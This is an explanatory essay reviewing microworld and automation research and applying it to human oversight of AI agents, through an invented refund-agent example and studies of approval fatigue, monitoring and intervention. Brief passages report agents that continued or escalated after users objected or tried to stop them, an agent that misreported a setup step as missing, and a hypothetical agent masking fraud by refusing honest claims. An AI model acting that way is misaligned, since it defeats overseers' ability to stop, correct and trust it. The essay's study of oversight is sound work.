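# What experiments with simulated dynamic systems imply for human oversight of opaque, adaptive AI

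## Microworlds, opaque systems and the work of an AI overseer

A microworld is a computer simulation of a changing system, such as a town, a company or a forest fire, that a participant in an experiment must control. Psychologists have used microworlds since the 1970s to study how people manage systems that have many connected parts, respond late and keep changing while the person in charge is thinking. People generally manage such systems badly. Tremblay, de Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) write in *CODEM*, a paper on a microworld of that name, that participants across such experiments perform only marginally better than random play, although they understand the rules and stay motivated. This is a sweeping summary that averages over very different tasks.

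These findings bear on the newer job of overseeing AI. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as editing files, running commands, sending messages or paying out money. An overseer is a person responsible for watching, correcting or stopping an AI system that does the work itself. An AI-run process is an ongoing operation in which AI agents make most of the decisions. Whether overseers will repeat the mistakes of microworld participants depends first on how much the two jobs have in common.

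### Two traditions of research

In the mid-1970s, the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his associates were dissatisfied with the standard tools of their discipline. Intelligence tests were weak predictors of how people coped with everyday problems, as Funke recounts in *Dynamic systems as tools for analysing human judgement* (2001), and laboratory puzzles were too simple and clearly defined. *Complex Problem Solving* (Dörner and Funke, 2017) gives the example of a false sum in matchsticks, IV = III + III, which the solver corrects by moving one stick to make VI. A mayor who wants a town to flourish can't do it in one move, and may not have a settled idea of what flourishing would be. A simulated town lets the experimenter pose that kind of problem and still control what happens in it. This involves "some unavoidable sacrifice of realism", according to Gonzalez, Vanyukov and Martin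 (2005) in *The Use of Microworlds to Study Dynamic Decision Making*.

Dörner's line of work, called complex problem solving, favored large microworlds. They began with about 20 variables (a tailor's shop), soon had 60, and reached some 2000 in the simulated town of Lohhausen. The researchers studied participants' behavior as a whole, including how they felt, and looked for the personal qualities that separated good players from bad ones.

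The other tradition, dynamic decision making, takes its name from a 1962 paper by the American psychologist Ward Edwards. The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer later gave it the definition most researchers use: a person makes a series of decisions that depend on one another, in real time, while the situation changes both by itself and because of what the person does. Researchers in this tradition tend to prefer smaller systems in which they can change one property, such as the length of a delay, and keep the rest constant. Funke explains that when two experiments use entirely different simulated worlds, nobody can tell whether a result comes from the factor under study or from some peculiarity of the task.

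The two camps are less sharply divided than this suggests. Funke traces complex problem solving itself to two sources, Dörner's large simulations and the British psychologist Donald Broadbent's experiments with very simple tasks, such as running a small sugar factory. Gonzalez (2025), in *Complex Problem Solving and Dynamic Decision Making*, argues that the two fields share simulated environments and methods but differ in theory. The main German theory tries to cover emotion and motivation as well as thought, and she judges it too imprecise to turn into a working program. Her own theory, from dynamic decision making, leaves out emotion and is an algorithm in which a person facing a choice recalls similar situations, weighs their outcomes by how readily they come to mind, and picks the option with the best blended result.

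Researchers still disagree about how large a microworld should be. Dörner and Funke complain that later tests, designed to fit into a school timetable, reduced the "complex" problem to a ticket machine or an MP3 player. They argue that people under real overload do things that such small tests don't provoke, such as acting hastily and ceasing to test their own assumptions. Their objection has merit, but a participant who fails in a world of 2000 variables could have failed for many different reasons. Conclusions about AI overseers should draw on both kinds of microworld, because small ones give better evidence about causes and large ones are more like a real job.

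### The properties that make a system hard to manage

A single example can illustrate all these properties. Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent settle refund claims. The agent reads each claim, looks up the order, and then pays, refuses or asks the customer for a photograph. The service manager who oversees the agent has told it to pay any claim under 40 euros without consulting her, and she looks at the totals once a week.

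The parts of this operation are connected. Refunds affect the budget, customer reviews, the warehouse and the number of people who make false claims. An action therefore tends to have side effects, which are changes to variables it was not meant to affect. For example, if the manager demands photographs to stop fraud, some honest customers may give up and shop elsewhere. Some connections form a feedback loop, in which an effect acts back on its own cause. When people hear that refunds are easy to get, more of them claim, the agent pays many of them, and the word spreads further.

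The agent pays a refund today, but the shop discovers that the returned parcel was empty only when someone in the warehouse opens it, perhaps three weeks later. The time between an action and when its effect becomes visible is the feedback delay, and during it the agent may have settled thousands more claims in the same way. Unsettled claims form a stock, a quantity that accumulates. New claims and settlements are the flows that fill and drain it.

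Some changes happen without anyone making a decision. Claims rise after Christmas even if the manager changes no settings, and a backlog can make itself longer because impatient customers write in twice. The system is nonstationary if its rules or parameters also change, for example when a new consumer law comes into force or a fraud ring discovers the 40-euro limit.

The manager sees the sum, the verdict and a one-sentence explanation, but she can't see the forum where customers trade tips or which details of the claim determined the decision. In an opaque system, some variables or causal links are hidden from the person in charge. Funke treats opacity as the experimenter's choice about what to show, not as a feature of the simulated system. This holds only in part for an AI agent. The shop could display more of the agent's log, but a fuller log would still not explain why the model judged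 one story believable and another not.

The agent is also an adaptive system, meaning that its responses change with experience, context or updates. It may keep notes on earlier cases, and its supplier may replace the underlying model overnight, so it may approve in May a kind of claim it refused in March. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists adaptation and learning among the factors that make a system harder for its operator to predict. If the average payout rises by a few cents a day, the manager is dealing with slow drift, a change too gradual for any single observation to look abnormal.

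It takes very few variables to produce trouble of this sort. Funke describes a system with two inputs, A and B, which the participant sets, and two outputs, Y and Z, which the participant can only influence:

Y(next) = 2 × A

Z(next) = 3 × A − 2 × B + 0.5 × Y + 0.9 × Z

Suppose everything starts at zero, and the participant sets A to 1 for one period and then back to 0. In the next period Y is 2 and Z is 3. One period later Y is back to 0, but Z has risen to 3.7, because it keeps nine tenths of its old value and receives a delayed contribution from Y. Z then declines slowly, to 3.33 and 3.0. Z therefore peaks after the participant has undone the action, and anyone who attributes the second rise to resetting A learns something false. The screen shows the values and their history, but the participant has to work out the equations. The weights in Funke's system, such as the 0.9, stay fixed,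 whereas an update to the refund agent amounts to changing them between sessions.

### What overseers of AI agents do

Much of what researchers know about this work comes from software developers, who adopted agents early. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, twelve of them at the researchers' own company. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners a year later and then surveyed 115. Both studies rely on self-reports, which are weaker evidence than direct observation. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that "human in the loop" covers several positions, each with different information and a different delay. For the refund manager, the positions would look roughly like this.

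| What she does | What she sees | When she can notice a wrong payment |
|---|---|---|
| Sets limits beforehand | Her own rules, and no claims yet | Only through some other check |
| Approves a plan | The agent's outline of how it will treat a type of claim | Before any payment, if the fault lies in the plan itself |
| Answers permission requests | One claim, its sum and the stated reason | Just before the payment |
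| Watches a run | The log of decisions as it grows | Seconds or minutes after the payment |
| Intervenes | Whatever an alarm or her own watching has turned up | Too late for past payments, in time for the next |
| Inspects results | Totals, samples, complaints | Days or weeks later |

A developer can set limits by writing standing instructions or a list of things the agent may never delete. Some of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees spent a lot of time on this. Others kept the default settings, and several felt they had little control over how the agent operated anyway. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan that gives reason for caution about rules made in advance. In the experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Those who wrote policies beforehand stopped fewer overreaching actions than those who approved each action individually or left the review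 to an automated model. When participants could set a rule, they mostly chose "ask me", which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act, and a person then approved most of the overreaching actions.

Developers pay more attention to plans, which they draft with the agent, and they divide the work into small pieces that they can test separately. But reviewing a plan does not expose errors in its execution. Zhu and Cai point out that someone who approves an outline has no way to catch a wrong value in a single command.

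Permission requests do cover single commands, but the number of requests is a problem. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about them, 47.7% said that they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) uses the common term for this, approval fatigue. What triggers a request also matters. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) distinguishes checkpoints that a designer fixes in advance from reviews that the software requests during a run, for instance because costs are accumulating. A checkpoint at 40 euros would miss a slow rise in 30-euro refunds, which a trigger on the running total could catch.

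Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and they noticed trouble from rough cues such as a run that took unusually long. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small and short. If so, the habit may not suit agents that work for hours. Agents are also hard to watch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes the record of a run as dense, long, quickly produced and spread across components that may change or disappear, and one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said it was impossible to perceive what an agent's sub-agents were doing. Some important choices never reach the user, and *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes a test of monitoring systems to address this gap.

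When something looks wrong, the overseer has to decide how serious it is. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) takes an example from the log of a real coding agent. The agent tried to read a file at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. It later reported a setup step as missing, although the source it had inspected contained that step. A supervisor who sees the first error could take over, check the agent's next claims more closely or let it carry on. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that correcting an agent mid-run often fails, and that they would rather stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

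The remaining form of oversight is inspection afterwards, which the developers discussed most. In the survey, 73.9% said that they review an agent's changes by hand and 67.0% that they check its logs or reasoning. Programmers can run tests within minutes and usually restore an earlier version, but the refund manager can do neither. Zhu and Cai write that if an agent has done something irreversible before a person hears of it, the exchange is notification rather than control. We can therefore learn little from either study of developers about people like the refund manager, whose problems take weeks to show.

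### Controlling a system and supervising a controller

If the refund operation were a microworld, the participant would control it directly, setting the payout rate every simulated week and seeing the claims come in. The manager instead supervises a controller. The engineer Thomas Sheridan worked out this distinction for aircraft autopilots and industrial robots, and *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) applies his account to coding agents. The supervisor plans, teaches the machine what to do, monitors it, intervenes, and learns from the outcome. An intervention usually leads back to teaching, and the supervisor uses what she has learned in the next plan.

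Putting an agent between the manager and the customers creates problems that a microworld without an agent cannot show. Lohhausen's mayors had to account only for the town and their own decisions. Here, the agent has to interpret the manager's instruction before it affects any customers, so any delay in the agent's response adds to the delay in the customers' response. When payouts rise, the manager also can't tell from the weekly total whether the customers or the agent changed.

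Supervising an agent also relieves the manager of work. The agent may settle routine claims faster and more consistently than she did, and it may spare her the kind of mistakes that some microworld participants made by operating the controls themselves. But she may also become less prepared to step in. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* reviews studies of older forms of automation, which found that more automation improves routine performance and often lightens the workload, but leaves operators less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation fails. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that close monitoring also undoes the autonomy for which people automated the process in the first place. It adds that Sheridan was thinking of machines with a clear ground truth. An autopilot's altitude is either right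 or wrong, but reasonable people can disagree about whether to give a refund.

Microworld experiments therefore measure how people control a system, and applying their results to people who supervise a controller requires separate evidence. Some microworlds come closer to supervision, such as CODEM, which has a second mode in which participants don't intervene and only use the system's causal structure and starting values to forecast how it will develop. Such forecasting is a fair part of monitoring. Even in this mode, though, participants don't have to judge whether a controller between them and the system has changed its behavior.

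## The argument from microworld errors to oversight errors

Anyone who expects AI overseers to repeat the mistakes of microworld participants relies on four premises:

1. People make systematic errors when they control systems with delays, accumulation and hidden links.
2. The errors come from those features and from the way people think, and not from the artificial games in which psychologists observed them.
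3. AI-run processes have the same features.
4. Overseers have nothing that compensates for the difficulty, such as expertise, colleagues, alarms or a stop button.

If all four premises are true, we should expect the manager who oversees the refund agent to misjudge a slowly growing problem much as the players of a simulated town do. But the evidence for each premise comes from different people doing different work, so strong support for one adds little support for the others.

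### Errors of people and errors of beginners

The *CODEM* paper summarizes poor results that are hard to blame on carelessness, since participants stay motivated. However, most participants are novices, and an hour with a simulated factory doesn't give them a factory manager's expertise. Apart from a few comparisons of students with managers in a simulated supply chain, we have learned little from microworlds about people who know their system well.

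Industrial plants offer better evidence about experience. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on people who run automated plants, describes process operators moving a plant's output to a new level. Experienced operators took as few actions as possible, and the output moved smoothly and quickly. When inexperienced operators did it, the output swung back and forth around the target. Experienced operators know how far to turn a control and when, so they needn't wait for the plant to respond before making the next move. Expertise can therefore overcome at least some of the problems caused by delayed responses.

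An overseer may not keep that expertise. Bainbridge argues that skill fades without use, so a good operator who has spent a long time watching an automated process "may now be an inexperienced one". She also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. Similarly, an online shop manager who settled claims herself for ten years may recognize a suspicious pattern that her successor, who has only seen the agent's totals, might miss.

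Overseers get plenty of practice working with agents, but people learn from practice only as far as they see the results. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to its maker, Anthropic. They learn little in that time about a mistake that surfaces three weeks later.

### Whether the features cause the errors

Small microworlds provide the best evidence that the features cause the errors. If participants do worse when the experimenter lengthens a delay and changes nothing else, the artificial setting can't explain the difference, because it was equally artificial before. *The future of problem solving research is not complexity, but dynamic uncertainty* (Osman and Verduga Palencia, 2019) defends unrealistic tasks such as the sugar factory on similar grounds, because researchers can use theory and modeling to derive precise hypotheses and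 test them there. Bainbridge's inexperienced operators also overcorrected, so the error is not confined to games.

It is hard to say which features are responsible. Osman and Verduga Palencia write that researchers still disagree about what makes a problem complex, and prefer to study uncertainty instead. They distinguish what a person doesn't know about a system from the noise in the system. This distinction matters for the refund manager. If microworld participants fail mainly because the system is unfamiliar, then someone who knows her shop should do much better than they do. If delay misleads even people who know about it, her knowledge will protect her less.

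### How far AI-run processes resemble microworlds

The refund operation has all the relevant features, but it is an invented example. Real incidents show that hidden links and late feedback do occur. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies reported failures of AI agents. In 38 of 152 incidents in which errors escaped notice, the agent kept acting on a false picture of the situation and carried the error into later steps without any visible failure. In another case, an academic outside the firm discovered the errors only after publication.

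They may still be unusual. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median stretch of uninterrupted work by Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. Almost half were in software engineering, and only 0.8% of all the actions appeared irreversible. A microworld in which feedback arrived within a minute and most actions could be undone would not be very hard.

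These figures are limited because Anthropic could only look at its customers' agents one action at a time and, as it acknowledges, could not reconstruct how the actions combined into longer sequences. In such data, a 30-euro refund looks harmless even if a thousand more follow it. The figures therefore show that most individual actions are low-risk, but not how many operations have a problem building up over many actions.

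### Watching a system instead of steering it

Microworld participants typically make errors in controlling a system, and an overseer may have no opportunity to make them. For example, if the refund agent correctly allows for the three-week delay, the manager has no chance to overcorrect.

Bainbridge would answer that watching is difficult in a different way. She cites vigilance research that found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. A controller can also conceal a fault by compensating for it, so that a trend becomes visible only when it is out of control. If the refund agent had to stay within a monthly budget, for example, it could offset rising fraud by refusing more honest claims, and the weekly total would look normal.

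Taking over is hard as well. Manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. Supervising a machine that decides better or faster than its supervisor raises a more basic problem. Bainbridge argues that the supervisor can't check the machine's decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

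Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists. When the system failed, people with poorer situation awareness (knowledge of what was happening at that moment) took longer to decide what to do. People who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from active to passive processing of information. Human factors researchers call the result the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

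A later meta-analysis of 18 studies supported the trade-off between better routine work and worse recovery from failure, according to Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. DOA stands for degree of automation, and the trade-off is called the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces.

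The most serious counterevidence comes from a study of experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full nuclear plant simulator. Situation awareness rose with more automation, and performance during failures did not show the decline that the model predicted. Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the plant failed, while the computerized procedures that assisted the crews kept working. They add that the awareness test measured whether crews knew which readings were important, not what the readings were, and that eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal an effect. The crews' own ratings did show a trend toward feeling out of the loop.

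Both sides have a point. The crews' situation resembles that of a refund manager whose agent works properly while the customers start behaving strangely. More automation did no evident harm in that experiment, but nobody in it had to notice the automation itself going wrong, which is a central part of overseeing an agent. Other work with experts is less favorable to the objection. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.) used expert participants in a complex control simulation and confirmed some laboratory results obtained with novices. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, uses data from both novices and licensed operators because each source has its own weaknesses.

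The out-of-the-loop research also gives a reason to expect failures of oversight, but it concerns lapses of attention, while the microworld argument concerns errors about delay and accumulation. A manager may understand delays perfectly but not be looking when a trend begins, or may study every weekly report and still misjudge how fast a backlog will grow. Evidence of the first kind of failure is therefore not evidence of the second.

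### Evidence from people who oversee agents

Studies of people who oversee AI are recent and mostly observational. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 people, 12 of whom used agents daily, and sorted the oversight work they found into four forms: a priori control, co-planning, real-time monitoring and post hoc review.

The developers took shortcuts in post hoc review. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed code, explanations and summaries for anything odd. When they knew little about a subject, they tended to trust the agent, and one had shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month before. The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary because nobody could read all the material in full. This seems fair for small coding tasks, which made up most of the interviewees'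 experience. But a fault that builds up over hundreds of tasks could pass all these checks, and we can't tell from the interviews how often that happens.

Usage data cover far more people in less detail. Anthropic's autonomy study found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without approving any actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, intervening when something goes wrong.

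That is a plausible reading and the best evidence against the idea that experience simply makes people passive. But we can't tell from a count of interruptions whether they came at the right moments. The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply technical context or corrections (32%) and to deal with an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Users can often see such problems at the time. These reasons were sorted by Claude, Anthropic's own model. The longtime users may also differ from those who gave up early.

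Permission requests give clearer evidence of what people miss. Users approve 97% of them but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high approval rate alone doesn't show that users miss dangerous commands, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research firm test 1,053 paid professional testers by replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

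Anthropic was arguing for its own automated replacement for these requests, and the testers had less reason to be careful than developers at work because they weren't working on their own projects. But low stakes don't easily explain why vigilance fell during a session. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) hypothesizes that developers, too, review less closely as requests accumulate.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that, over longer periods, people who review code written by agents approve more of it and scrutinize it less. It analyzes 11,429 reviews by 400 repeat reviewers, some followed for as long as 178 days. The agents may have improved over those months, which would justify some of the extra approvals. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a small study of 12 people, found that participants could describe paying less attention but might not recognize it as it happened. An overseer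 who didn't recognize it wouldn't know when to try harder.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* builds on such findings to make a stronger claim, that overseeing agents weakens people's ability to oversee them. People who delegate work to an agent look for evidence and question it less often, so they lose practice in the skills oversight requires. They get even less practice when the agent rarely needs help. Developers also train models on human feedback, so poor oversight could affect later models. The argument is coherent, but this is a position paper, and part of its evidence on declining skills comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. It also relies on the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues and shares an author with that study, so it doesn't independently confirm their findings.

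### Colleagues, alarms and the stop button

A microworld participant usually works alone, whereas an overseer may have colleagues, logs, automatic alarms and the power to halt everything. This is a strong reason to think these aids may at least partly compensate for the difficulty of the system, but they differ a good deal in what they can do.

Nuclear plants have good reason to rely on crews, since colleagues may notice what one person overlooks. But Osman and Verduga Palencia treat it as an open question whether people working together understand cause and effect better than people working alone. If everyone on a team reads the same weekly total, the team also has only one chance of seeing the problem.

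Bainbridge considered alarms essential because people can't watch for rare events. She also asked who would notice when the alarm system stopped working, and warned that a mass of flashing lights confuses an operator. She thought less of logs, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. AI agents now keep the logs themselves, so people no longer have even that small reason to look at the figures.

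Automatic checks have improved greatly since then. In Anthropic's experiment, a classifier (a program that judges each action before the agent takes it) blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers mostly approved, and it did not get worse as sessions grew longer. This is good evidence that a machine can make up for human fatigue. But the danger was apparent from the commands themselves, and gradual overpayment may involve no such command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

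The ability to halt an agent is useful when someone uses it in time. Some participants in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) stopped an agent before it could make an unrecoverable mistake, particularly in tasks that earlier errors had forced them to repeat. They could anticipate the mistake because they had already seen it happen, but people rarely get such practice with problems that develop slowly.

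Halting can also come too late or fail altogether. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* counts 60 incidents involving the window for intervention. In 54 of them, users regained control only after a consequential action had begun or finished. In a separate group of 42 failed interventions, 25 agents continued or escalated after the user objected, and 17 kept running after an attempt to interrupt them. These are all reported failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often stopping an agent works.

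Even a working stop button may not end the problem. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight has to be stabilized instead. The refund operation lies between these cases because the manager can switch off the agent in a second, but claims will then pile up until someone settles them.

Undoing the damage might matter more than preventing it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests checkpoints from which developers can restore an earlier state, so that they needn't catch every error before approving an action. Someone must still notice the error eventually, and this kind of recovery works better for files than for money. Even files are hard to protect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review had contributed to 105 of 290 reports of damage by agents, mostly because users had let the agent act without asking.

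### What each premise would need

To show that experienced people also make these errors, researchers would have to test people with years of experience with a particular system, on problems with delayed effects. They would also have to separate experience of running the system from experience of watching an agent run it, since Bainbridge gives reasons to think that only running it preserves skill.

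Showing that delay, accumulation and hidden links cause the errors requires experiments that vary each one separately while keeping participants' knowledge of the system the same. If participants stopped making the errors once the system was fully explained to them, ignorance would be the better explanation.

To find out whether AI-run processes have these features, companies would have to follow whole operations over months and measure how long mistakes take to become visible, how much damage accumulates in the meantime and how much of it is reversible. Records of single actions don't contain this information.

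Finally, testing the claim that overseers have nothing to compensate for their errors would require directly comparing people with and without colleagues, alarms, logs and a working stop button. *Looks Fine to Me* provides part of this comparison in a controlled study of 36 people, which compares oversight of correct, silently flawed and visibly failing outputs. To match the refund manager's problem, the flaw would have to grow a little each week, with no single output that looks wrong.

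## Delayed effects and the search for their cause

When feedback is delayed, the person in charge may overcorrect while waiting, and may trace the result to the wrong decision once it arrives. Psychologists have studied the first problem since the 1980s. The second has received less attention, especially where several AI systems could have caused the result.

### Three kinds of delay

*Heuristics in dynamic decision making* (Brehmer and Elg, 2005) distinguishes three delays, all of which can occur in the refund operation. For example, the manager might tell the agent to require photographs of damaged goods.

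- Dead time is the interval before the system starts to respond. If the agent applies new instructions only to claims opened after the weekend, nothing changes until Monday.
- A time constant is the time a decision needs to take effect. False claims may fall gradually over several weeks, as word spreads that the shop now asks for evidence.
- An information delay is the interval between the effect and the news of it. Fraud may already have fallen, but the warehouse is still opening parcels from three weeks ago.

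All three delays look the same to the manager, who has acted but sees no change in the weekly total. Brehmer and Elg point out that she needs more information to tell which delay she faces. The right response depends on the type of delay. If it is dead time, she should check that the agent has received the instruction. If it is a time constant, she should act early, and if it is an information delay, she should remember that the figures are old.

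### How a sensible correction can make things worse

Suppose the agent has been paying out 100 euros a day too much for the past month. Every Monday the manager tightens or loosens its rules by enough to remove half of the error in her report. The new rules work at once, and nothing else changes. If her report is current, the error halves every week. If the report describes the situation three weeks earlier, the error follows this rule:

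error next week = error this week − ½ × error three weeks ago

A negative number in the table means that the agent pays too little and refuses honest customers.

| Week | Error with current reports | Error with reports three weeks old | What the old report shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 12.5 | −50 | 100 |
| 4 | 6.3 | −100 | 50 |
| 5 | 3.1 | −125 | 0 |
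| 6 | 1.6 | −125 | −50 |
| 7 | 0.8 | −100 | −100 |
| 8 | 0.4 | −50 | −125 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 12.5 | −125 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 75 | −100 |
| 11 | under 0.1 | 125 | −50 |
| 12 | under 0.1 | 150 | 12.5 |

With reports that are accurate but old, the manager has solved the problem by week 2, but she doesn't know it and tightens the rules three more times. She first learns of an underpayment in week 6, when it has already reached 125 euros a day. The swings then grow, to 150 euros too much in week 12 and 178 too little in week 19.

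The outcome depends on both the delay and the size of the correction. If the reports were two weeks old, she would still overshoot, but the swings would shrink. With reports three weeks old, she could avoid overshooting by removing only a tenth of the reported error each week, but the agent would still be overpaying by 14 euros a day in week 12. This calculation applies only to a fixed rule. Experiments are needed to find out whether people follow such a rule or adapt it once they know about the delay.

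### Fires and factories

Brehmer studied delay with a microworld called NEWFIRE, in which the participant is a fire chief looking at a map of a forest. A spotter plane reports fires, the chief sends out firefighting units, and the units report where they are and what they are doing. *Achieving what cannot be done* (Brehmer and Nählinder, 2004) summarizes his earlier experiments. Participants could cope with the time constants, which are how long units took to reach a fire and put it out, by quickly sending many units. They had considerable trouble with dead time and delayed reports. Brehmer and Nählinder suggest this may be because participants can watch a unit travel across the map but have to infer the other two delays. If so, the manager's delay is the harder kind, because nothing on her screen shows a parcel waiting to be opened.

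Participants handled even the visible delay crudely. Brehmer and Nählinder had ten students fight fires near the base, which needed one unit, and distant fires, which needed four because they would spread before help arrived. The students sent an average of 3.2 units to the near fires and 4.2 to the distant ones. They had also repositioned almost all their units before any fire broke out. When participants couldn't reposition units in advance, they no longer distinguished between the two kinds of fire. Brehmer and Elg later gave 46 students 60 practice fires with feedback on each. The students didn't learn the time constants and kept sending more units than necessary.

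These experiments show that people manage with a rough rule. *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989) tested whether they do worse with a longer delay by varying its length. Participants adjusted a factory's production over 30 periods to keep its inventory on target. Their production also affected future sales, and Diehl varied the strength of this effect and whether it came at once, after two periods or after four. He told participants the conditions before each trial. He scored them by dividing the lowest possible cost by their actual cost, so a perfect score was 1. The average was 0.70 when production had no effect on sales, and between 0.44 and 0.56 when the effect was strongest. The length of the delay made no detectable difference.

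Diehl's result is some evidence against the view that delay is harmful in itself, but only nine people completed the experiment, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The delay was also in a side effect of production, not in the reports, and participants knew its length. The result is therefore compatible with Brehmer's, and it raises the possibility that a delay does less harm when people know how long it is.

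The finding about feedback strength has better support. In *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, Paich and Sterman (1992) had 122 students, most of them in business school, launch a simulated product up to five times. New factory capacity took about a year to arrive in every version, but the strength of word of mouth and the product's lifetime varied. Participants did much worse when the feedback was strong. They improved with practice on average, but practice did not reduce the harm from strong feedback. This suggests that a three-week delay in the refund operation is more dangerous when customers tell each other how easy it is to get a refund.

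### Why people respond to delay by acting more

One reason is that a large response is often correct. A fire grows while the units are on their way, so a chief who sends only as many as it needs now will send too few. Brehmer and Elg describe the usual response as acting "rapidly and massively", and in a forest fire the harm from this is mostly some unnecessary trips. The same response does more harm when the problem is already shrinking but reports of the change arrive late, as in the refund example.

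The other reason is that an action with no visible result looks too weak. Sterman (1989), in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, put 49 people in charge of a simulated industry that produces capital goods such as machines. They included students, economists and several company presidents and chief executives. Total demand rose once, by about 10%, and outside customers' orders then stayed constant. The best response would have raised capacity to a peak of 630 units and restored balance five periods after the rise. Participants' capacity first peaked at about 1,700 units on average, excluding one extreme case, and only four of the 49 restored balance within the game's 36 periods.

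New capacity arrived late, so the shortage kept growing after participants had ordered enough to end it. They ordered more, and many gave too little weight to what they had ordered but not yet received. Sterman remarks that it is difficult to stop ordering when the gap is largest, although the best strategy requires it. The refund manager makes the same error in weeks 2 to 4, when she keeps tightening the rules because the report still shows an overpayment. In the experiment, though, delay was only one cause of the swings, since the participants' own orders also added to demand.

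In an experiment with a simulated service firm, *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* found that longer delays drew people toward options with quick returns, even when these were far from the best available. An overseer with the same preference might favor a spending cap, which lowers this week's total, over better fraud checks that take a month to show results.

### Two AI advisers and a lost battle

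In these experiments, when something went wrong, the main possible causes the participants had to consider were their own decisions. An overseer may also have to consider the actions of several agents. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, used a naval game to study a situation closer to the overseer's. The player commands an aircraft carrier and five aircraft, and tries to damage an enemy carrier while protecting their own. A game lasts up to seven minutes, with one decision a minute. For each decision, one AI adviser, DefenseAI, recommends how many aircraft to keep near home, and another, OffenseAI, recommends how many to send to attack. The player has 30 seconds to follow or overrule them while the battle continues.

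Thirty video game players took part, and Parakh and Feigh analyzed data from 26 of them. Each played six games that counted. The advisers were well trained in the medium and hard games and poorly trained in the easy ones. Half of the players saw how confident each adviser was. Neither adviser gave the best advice. DefenseAI tended to recommend sending out several defenders together as soon as enemies appeared, but players scored higher when they sent defenders late and a few at a time. OffenseAI recommended attacking early, and the timing of attacks affected the score less.

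Players changed their approach more after some bad results than after good ones. After a final score of zero, players who had focused on attack or defended in DefenseAI's style switched strategies more often than those who had played very defensively. Players also shifted toward caution more after heavy losses than after big wins (p = 0.043). The difference between milder losses and wins was not statistically significant (p = 0.135).

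Among players who kept the same overall strategy, those who had attacked early often switched to attacking late after a bad game, but mostly kept their timing after a good one. They were changing the decision OffenseAI advised them on, although changing the timing of their defense would have improved their scores more. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players tended to blame the wrong AI agent.

The players' behavior fits this conclusion but doesn't establish it. A questionnaire after each game asked whether either adviser had made a completely incorrect suggestion, but Parakh and Feigh did not analyze the answers. They offer another plausible explanation, that players thought they had lost because they had too few defenders and therefore held aircraft back. Players who reasoned this way chose the wrong remedy but did not necessarily blame OffenseAI.

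It is also unclear how much delay contributed to the changes in strategy. Parakh and Feigh did not compare early with late feedback, and the current scores were always on the screen, so players could often see a heavy defeat coming. The order of the games is another problem, because hard games produced many of the bad scores and any game that followed a hard one was easier. The statistical models included the previous strategy and result but not the difficulty of the next game, so some of the changes may have been responses to that difficulty.

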